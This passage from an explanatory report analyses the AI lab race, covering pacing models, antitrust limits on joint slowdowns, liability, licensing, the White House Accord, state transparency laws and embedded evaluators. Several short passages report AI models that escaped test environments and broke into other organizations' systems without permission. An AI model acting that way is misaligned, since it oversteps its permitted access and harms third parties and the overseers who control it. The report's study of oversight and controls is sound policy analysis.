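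There is no good public evidence on whether rivals slowed in response to the pauses. The pauses were probably too short for any response to be visible, since two weeks is only a third of Google's estimated six-week lag behind the leaders. OpenAI paused in September because of its own security problem, so rivals had little reason to see that pause as an invitation to slow down together.

In Gan's model, a lab that cuts its capability research almost to nothing on its own achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. A smaller cut by one lab achieves a slightly larger share of the benefit of the same cut by all three labs. If one lab reduces capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three went to 10 percent, the chance would fall to 52 percent.

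Rivals might speed up when one lab slows slightly. In the three-lab model, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so theory is little help in predicting how rivals would respond to a short pause.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the pace a common rule would set would fail, because each lab could gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise because a firm that breaks it starts a race it would rather avoid. The two models disagree mainly because the labs in Gan's model can't retaliate. Real labs can, but retaliation deters a lab only if its rivals notice the breach before its lead becomes too large to close.

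Anthropic's delay is a better test than OpenAI's pauses because it is longer and Amodei presented it as part of a plan for the whole industry. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, a leader slows down, its rival catches up, and then both advance with safety. The test in early 2027 will be what OpenAI and Google do if they catch up with Anthropic or pass it.

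### Would an agreement be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab can slow down by itself for any reason, but if several labs agree to slow down, they are agreeing to give customers less than competition would have, much as if carmakers agreed to delay next year's models.

A good motive doesn't by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because, under antitrust law, competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs would be making a similar argument if they said they had to agree to slow down because competition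 made them reckless.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal when the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with Amodei, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A longer version of the story by Huamani (2026) adds that the plaintiffs cite the employees' statement as an early sign of coordination. They accept that any of the companies may decide on its own to slow down, and object only to what they call "collective restraint".

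The line between independent conduct and an agreement is hard to draw in a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves by watching each other, without making an agreement, and American law generally allows competitors to copy one another independently. But firms that are already racing need a reason to expect that the others will slow down too. The obvious way to provide one is for their leaders to say they will slow down, and the plaintiffs describe such statements as making a deal.

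Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver would let labs discuss common limits without risking lawsuits, in which private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, but it wouldn't make any lab slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it would be most useful in the middle region of risk, where firms want to slow down but need to coordinate. Firms in the low-risk region wouldn't want to slow down, and those in the high-risk region could do so without a waiver.

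Work on patent races suggests that competing firms spend more on research than is best for them as a group, so an agreement to slow down could save labs a great deal of money even if AI were harmless. Fudenberg and Koh leave out this motive because development costs nothing in their model. The motive gives antitrust officials good reason to be suspicious, and they are. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* says that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, questioned the companies' sincerity. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought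 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The labs may not need a new law for much of what they want to do. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller agrees that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that labs can hold safety talks without it. Gan notes that the Justice Department already weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harms, and he would treat standards for safety and pacing differently from agreements on prices or output.

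Sharing test methods or accident reports is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. A joint limit on the speed of progress would do the most to slow a race, but it is much harder to defend because it restricts what the labs compete on.

### Should the leading companies set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Amodei is sincere but the wrong person to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current leader, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Amodei had compared outside evaluators in AI labs to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that an industry tends to capture monitors without legal backing. His example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting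 firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

In his November essay, Amodei now proposes a law under which testers could block Anthropic's own training runs. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, states should be free to go further in most areas, and compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to regulate itself would be unlikely to ask for these things. Still, a lab that writes the first draft of a law has a lot of influence over what the law covers.

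Whether pacing favours the leader depends on the kind of limit. If every lab must wait the same number of weeks, the leader stays ahead, which may be why Amodei could promise time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If no lab may exceed a set level of capability, the leader must stop there while the others catch up. Karpf's suspicion therefore applies more to Amodei's waiting period than to Pachocki's limits. However, a capability limit could still protect all the leading labs from a newcomer with a better method.

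Anthropic's delay of its own training is harder to explain as self-interest, since its rivals have made no matching promise. But the delay may have hurt the company less than it seems. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm.

Amodei's broader defence is what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading lab's good practices so as not to lose staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also has to keep building more capable models to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Competition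 for recruits could plausibly spread practices that require little sacrifice, but a rival that matched Anthropic's delay would give up a chance to overtake it.

Karpf would rather have the government set the rules, starting with more aggressive enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. The current administration has shown little interest in setting a pace for AI development. Its accord with six AI and chip companies, signed on 29 September, covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

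## Do liability, safety duties and audits slow a race?

A government can make carelessness more expensive without setting a limit on how fast labs develop AI. The oldest way is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others. A lab that expects to pay for accidents has a self-interested reason to consider the hazard externality, the part of the danger that would otherwise fall on other people.

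### What liability changes

Suppose a lab could spend a few more months testing a model before release. Waiting would cost the lab $2 billion in sales and remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage to other people. On average, waiting prevents $10 billion of damage, far more than the lost sales, so society is better off if the lab waits. The table uses these invented numbers to show when the lab is better off too.

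| Situation | Average damages the lab pays if it doesn't wait | Cost of waiting | The lab's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 billion | Release now |
| Full liability | $10 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| Full liability, but the lab has only $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Release now |
| Full liability, but victims can prove the cause only one time in ten | $1 billion | $2 billion | Release now |
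| Full liability, and waiting cuts the lab's chance of a $200 billion prize by 5 percentage points | $10 billion | $12 billion | Release now |

A company can't pay more than it has, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, liability gives it no further reason to avoid a larger one. The leading labs could pay for most accidents. OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But that valuation depends on future profits, and OpenAI would probably lose much of it if it caused a disaster.

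Harm from AI can also be hard to trace. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model, modifies it and uses it in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was, let alone whether its developer was careless.

The prize is a different kind of problem, because a big enough one makes a lab race even if courts make it pay for all the harm it causes. In the last row of the table, the lab loses $10 billion of expected winnings by waiting, but this isn't a loss to society, because a rival wins the prize instead. Liability still helps, since with full liability the lab waits, though only if the prize is worth less than $160 billion, and with none it wouldn't wait even if there were no prize.

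### Punitive damages and insurance

In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys the value of every lab, so none could pay damages afterwards. The law can therefore influence a lab's decisions about such a risk only by making the lab pay beforehand.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed expanding the use of punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts usually award these damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would also award them after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, even if nobody had been reckless.

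In the example above, a lab with $100 billion would leave $900 billion of a trillion-dollar accident unpaid. At a 1 percent chance, the unpaid damage averages $9 billion. Suppose releasing early also brings a 20 percent chance of a small accident that has the same cause and does $50 million of damage. A court could make up the missing $9 billion by charging the lab $45 billion in punitive damages if the small accident happened.

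That would be 900 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, it had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's conduct could have done much more harm than it did. For Weil's proposal to work, courts would have to follow *TXO*.

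It also works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the chance of a small accident were 2 percent instead of 20, the punitive damages would have to be $450 billion, which the lab couldn't pay either.

Weil would also require labs to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer charges its premium before anything goes wrong and has its own reasons to inspect the lab. If the law required $500 billion of cover in the example, a fair premium for a 1 percent risk would be $5 billion. The lab could avoid that premium by waiting, which would cost it $2 billion.

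Insurers probably would not sell such a policy. Even American nuclear plants, which have had a special insurance scheme since 1957, have only about $16 billion of cover for a single accident. Insurers also set premiums from past losses, and there have been none from an AI catastrophe.

Even under a perfect charge of this kind, labs would still compete for the prize. In Gan's model, that competition alone keeps the chance of catastrophe at 33 percent. The model leaves out harm to the public, and a charge that also covered that harm would slow the labs further.

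### Licences and safety cases

Under liability law, a lab decides how careful to be and can be made to pay afterwards for harm it causes. Under a licensing system, the lab needs permission before it trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. Licensing works even if the lab couldn't pay for an accident or nobody could trace the harm to it. But the regulator has to know in advance which precautions to require, while a court can decide after seeing what went wrong.

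A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A regulator can require a safety case for a licence, so that the developer has to show that its system is safe instead of the regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

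Such a rule can slow a race even if it sets no limit on speed. If no lab can make a convincing case for its next model, all of them, including the leader, have to wait. The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan uses to set up his model, includes a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters judged that this system would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumes it would have the same effect as a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff. The 40 percent figure is a guess about a good licensing system, and one whose assessors approved everything would reduce the risk much less.

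### When do penalties for unsafe work help?

Enforcing safety can also do harm if it prevents risks that are worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when this happens.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers race through a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and, in the paper's main example, 1.5 times as fast. The developers share each round's earnings in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely risks a setback in which it loses everything. Inspectors may also catch it, and it then earns nothing for that round. The researchers worked out which behaviour would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the more successful ones.

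In the model, a race is short if the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is much larger than one round's earnings, so that only the prize matters. Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast. If *p* is the risk of a setback, unsafe work is better for the pair when 1.5(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is below about 33 percent.

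However, an unsafe developer that faces a safe one wins the whole prize. If we measure earnings as a share of the prize per round, a safe developer earns 0.5 against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 1.5(1 − *p*) against a safe opponent and 0.75(1 − *p*) against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour spreads if its total across both opponents, 0.5, exceeds the unsafe total of 2.25(1 − *p*), which requires a risk *p* above 78 percent.

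| Risk of a setback | Better for both developers | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

With more than two developers, the middle range extends upward, and there is no longer a range in which safe behaviour spreads by itself. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

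To deter unsafe work in a short race, a penalty has to affect the prize itself. In one of the paper's examples, the risk of a setback is 60 percent and inspectors catch half of all unsafe work, yet unsafe behaviour still takes over because losing a round's earnings matters little to a developer that can still win the prize. Han and colleagues found that also taking away the earnings from all later rounds made no difference. By the same arithmetic as above, a 45 percent chance of disqualification would be enough to make safe behaviour spread in this example.

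In a long race, each round's earnings matter more because the prize is so distant. In the paper's example, the developers share 4 units a round and safety costs each developer 1 unit, so two safe developers earn 1 unit each. With a 20 percent risk of a setback and no inspections, two unsafe developers earn an average of 1.6 units each, and unsafe behaviour spreads. If inspectors catch unsafe work half the time, the paper's formulas show that safe behaviour spreads instead and average earnings fall to 1 unit each.

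The result that inspections leave developers poorer is a weak argument against inspections in AI, because it doesn't count harm to the public. Inspections would be worthwhile if unsafe work harmed the public by more than 0.6 units per developer in each round.

Frontier AI resembles a long race in that labs earn a lot from the models they already sell. But a lab that expects to automate AI research soon and then pull far ahead may behave as if the race were short. Fines that matter to an ordinary software company might then have little effect on the lab.

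### Does the market reward safety?

Han and colleagues assume that developers suffer the setbacks from their own unsafe work. In practice, a business that uses a lab's model often pays instead. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that sells several competing businesses access to its AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The lab first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the business bears the cost.

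Competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, and the agency ignores the losses this causes them. Labs spend too much on speed for a similar reason, but here the effect favours safety.

The lab, on the other hand, may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose that safety training costing $6 million would save the businesses $10 million. If the lab can negotiate for only half of those savings, it would get $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training.

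In Tsoy's model, making the lab liable for accidents has similar results to making the businesses liable, presumably because the lab and the businesses adjust the fee to reflect who pays. A minimum safety standard works better than liability, and it raises spending on safety whether it applies to the lab or to the businesses. But a strict standard also lowers profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the lab out of the market.

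Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. It also has only one lab, so it can't show how a race would affect safety. Its results suggest that customers will pay to avoid accidents that cost them money. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

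According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text, each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
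2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the mention of hacking. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

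The Accord creates no legal requirements or penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House set some after meeting with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no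 deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release its next frontier model before an auditor had completed any assessment.

Breaking these promises could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that violated their own privacy policies. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the administration's AI task force. But the commission would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as vague as having "robust" controls. Private lawsuits may be a bigger threat. If a lab ignored an auditor's warning about a weakness, victims of a later accident would have strong evidence of negligence.

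### Can audits slow a race?

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because a lab still gains as much by arriving early. None of the four layers changes how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab will accept the delay. Putting the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would still let each lab choose its own speed.

But audits might make labs put more effort into safety. To estimate how much the extra effort could achieve, Gan raises the share of compute that every lab must devote to safety research above the usual 5 percent.

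| Compute for safety | Compute racing labs spend on capability | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance of catastrophe with a common pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research reduces the danger that speed adds, so the labs speed up, as drivers with better brakes might. Even when a quarter of all compute goes to safety, a race is still about 13 times as likely to end in catastrophe as development at a common pace.

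The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 percent increase in productivity would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

Audits can still be useful. With 25 percent of compute going to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls by 21 percentage points even though the labs speed up. Gan's formulas imply that it would fall to about 46 percent if the labs didn't speed up, so the extra speed cancels only about a quarter of the benefit.

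The model may also overstate how much labs would speed up, because it leaves out the revenue from serving customers. A lab that uses 25 percent of its compute for safety and 75 percent for capability has none left for its customers, and real labs need that revenue. The Accord also doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety, so the 21 points are better read as the possible effect of a demanding law than as a forecast for the Accord.

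Gan's model also leaves out the most direct way an audit could slow a lab. If an auditor finds that a lab's monitoring doesn't work, the lab might have to stop training until it fixes the problem. The Accord requires companies to fix problems but doesn't require them to stop work in the meantime. Requiring labs to stop training would make the audit much more like a licence, and a careless lab could then lose time.

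### The administration's case

The administration is unlikely to see Gan's conclusion as a criticism, because it doesn't want to slow the race. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

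There are good arguments for this approach. The labs know their own systems better than any regulator does, and they can revise a voluntary standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. The Accord includes all three leading American labs and does not rule out legislation. In Han and colleagues' model, enforcing safety does harm when the risk is low, which is also some reason for caution about enforcement.

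But the risk may not be low, and three of the six signatories had just disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments. Huang defended the Accord by saying "safety is how trust is earned". Tsoy's results partly support him, because businesses have reason to pay for models that make fewer costly mistakes. That incentive is weakest for catastrophic risks, which are the main reason to worry about a race.

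The administration also opposes an antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown, as Law360 reported, so its policy leaves each lab to choose its own speed. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Two months later, he proposed a binding law.

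## Does transparency calm a race or speed it up?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose information about their work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws don't limit how fast developers can build AI, so they can affect the race only through how labs and governments use the disclosed information.

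A disclosure can reveal how capable a lab's models are, how carefully the lab works, what has gone wrong there, or how its methods work. In formal models of AI races, each kind of disclosure has a different effect, and some make the race worse.

### How capable is the rival?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams give up safety for a better chance of finishing first. The paper compares teams that know nobody's ability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Skipping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score, so doing so can outweigh any difference in ability when abilities range from 0 to 0.5, but not always when they range from 0 to 2.

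| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, abilities from 0 to 0.5 | Chance of disaster, abilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 23% |

A race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks.

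Whether revealing a rival's ability helps as well depends on how much ability matters. If it matters a lot, secrecy is safer. Teams that know only their own ability take big risks when they are weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Teams that can see each other's ability take risks whenever they are closely matched, which happens more often than both being weak. If ability matters little, revealing it can be safer, because teams that can't see each other's ability cut corners heavily anyway, while a team that sees it is well behind may let the leader win.

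Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same model. The higher a race's "decisiveness", the less luck matters. A team with a lead of 0.2 points wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 77 percent at 6, and is certain to win only if decisiveness is unlimited.

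In the model's main example, enmity is 0.9 and abilities range from 0 to 1.44. Revealing every team's ability makes the race more dangerous if decisiveness is above 6 and safer if it is below. Luck matters more when decisiveness is lower, so a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory over a close rival. As decisiveness falls, teams that know each other's abilities therefore become more careful faster than teams that don't.

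The paper illustrates this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without offering proof, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own missiles. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that credible information might have prevented that rush. But by their own figures, the United States had 40 missiles when it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up came after the Americans knew they were ahead.

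Their example of public information making a close race worse is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to speed up its space programme. The rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so it is hard to treat the two cases as separate tests.

The market for AI models doesn't look very decisive at present, since several labs make money even as their rankings change. Publishing test scores is therefore more likely to calm the leading labs than to provoke them. That could change if labs come to believe that a small lead in automated research would decide the race. We can't use the model to estimate how close that point is, because its measure of decisiveness doesn't translate into weeks or months of lead.

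### Models that rivals can't see

Labs already know a lot about their rivals' released models, but much less about the ones used internally. In an extension of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new AI model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race until its rival responds. If safety research advances capabilities half as fast as racing does, a one-year delay in responding gives the cheater a lead worth half a year of racing. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than the cheater, so the lead lasts.

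Whether transparency calms a race depends on the size of the hazard. Transparency doesn't help if the hazard is too low for slowing down to be worthwhile, or high enough that a firm would slow down even against a racing rival. In between, firms keep to a slower pace only if they would learn soon enough that a rival had sped up.

The earlier example used a discount rate of 15 percent and a constant hazard of 0.06 a year. With those numbers, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about two years. With a hazard of 0.055, the limit is about one year. Labs rarely hold models back that long, so secrecy looks like a minor problem in this example. But if profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would fall to about eleven weeks and five weeks. A delay that is harmless today could therefore make pacing impossible once AI development speeds up.

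### How careful is the rival?

Evidence that a rival is being careful should help in a stag hunt, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. But better monitoring can backfire even in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies two firms that can each stop developing for good. When one firm stops, the other learns of it only after a random delay, and each suspects that the other might be a reckless type that never stops.

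If firms are very slow to learn what each other is doing, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice in time if it stops. Learning sooner shortens the race, but it also makes waiting less risky, so each firm may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore keep both firms from stopping immediately when they otherwise would have. With a further improvement, both stop immediately again, because each can count on its rival to see that it has stopped and follow almost at once.

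If trust is low enough, every outcome in the model is a disaster. In practice, a slow or partial inspection scheme might lead each lab to wait for the next report on its rival before slowing down.

Reports on how much a lab spends on safety are weaker still. Gan points out that monitoring safety spending, unlike publishing research, leaves each lab's discoveries private and so lets a lab get ahead.

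### Warnings and incidents

A lab that discovers a dangerous capability can warn the people who would have to defend against it, but rivals may also learn from the warning that the lab has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Defenders respond by reducing the risk, while a rival decides whether to speed up its own research.

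In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of labs that find evidence of a danger have also made an important advance. The rival benefits from speeding up only if it thinks the chance that a lab has made an advance is at least 60 percent. Labs with an advance lose more than other labs if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 percent of the advanced labs that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the labs that find one but have made no advance. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

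These warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. A larger reward produces more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after every one, and the overall risk rises. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely in the model. The lab would suffer in an accident too, so it warns only if it expects the defenders' response to reduce the risk more than the rival's haste increases it. This result may not hold if a warning protects the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

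Compulsory public reporting would do worse in this example. Advanced labs could no longer keep quiet, so 70 percent of reports would come from labs with an advance. The rival would know this and would always speed up. Each report would then raise the risk of an accident by 4 percentage points through haste and lower it by only 3 through better defences.

Adding a confidential channel works much better than relying on public warnings alone. Suppose labs can also report privately to defenders, and a private report protects somewhat less than a public one. The rival then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, nearly a third of labs with evidence report it publicly or privately, and accident risk falls more than six times as much.

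The same reasoning probably applies to incident reports. If a lab reports that its model escaped a test environment and broke into other organizations' systems, rivals learn that the lab's safeguards failed, but also that the model is good at hacking.

### What if labs published their methods?

Gan finds that transparency calms a race if every lab publishes every finding immediately, even though each publication helps rivals catch up. All the labs then work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so they no longer have a reason to race.

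Immediate publication also removes the hazard externality. If all findings are public, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as extra research by all three labs would. The lab therefore weighs a third of the benefit, instead of all of it, against its usual third of the danger. Benefit and danger would be in the same proportion under a common rule, so the labs slow to the pace that rule would set.

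Real open releases are very different, for three reasons that Gan gives:

- They come late. By Gan's formula, a three-month head start over two level rivals still raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 38 percent.
- Labs keep some of their research private. An open-weight release, for example, may reveal little about how the lab trained the model or what it is working on next.
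- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Publication could also help criminals, and a lab has little reason to give up its advantage unless the others do so at the same time. Gan's result therefore mainly helps explain what drives a race, and it doesn't show that today's open releases slow one.

Labs or countries could instead share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because breaking it would end the sharing.

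### What do the state laws reveal?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

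New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publication rules and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The table also includes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a lab.

| Source of information | What it reveals | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and model reports | How the lab manages catastrophic risks, with summaries of its assessments | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; report due when a model is released |
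| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Risks from models used inside the lab | California's emergency services office | Normally every three months |
| SB 53 incident reports | Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days |
| RAISE Act incident reports | Safety incidents | New York State | Within 72 hours |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and working practices | The evaluators | During development |

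SB 53 mostly sends sensitive information to the state and keeps it from rivals, which is sensible if Ding is right about warnings. Labs may also remove trade secrets from what they publish, so the law reveals little about their methods. But this confidentiality also means that SB 53 does little about the secrecy problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because California may learn that a lab has a much stronger internal model without the lab's competitors finding out.

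The published frameworks are the most visible result so far. For example, Anthropic's December 2025 framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The incident reports are harder to judge because the state keeps them confidential and will not publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake. The public knows about this year's escapes from test environments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta because the companies disclosed them, so voluntary disclosure has so far revealed more about incidents than the law has.

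Employees could fill some of the gaps in transparency, but SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover those whose job is to manage serious risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices that the company is secretly speeding up development may therefore have less protection than a safety researcher.

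California is still deciding how to build on the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

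### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators come closest to solving the problem of hidden models. Anthropic had promised them employee-like access, and Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with them. He has not yet pointed to any findings from this work. In May, the evaluation group METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

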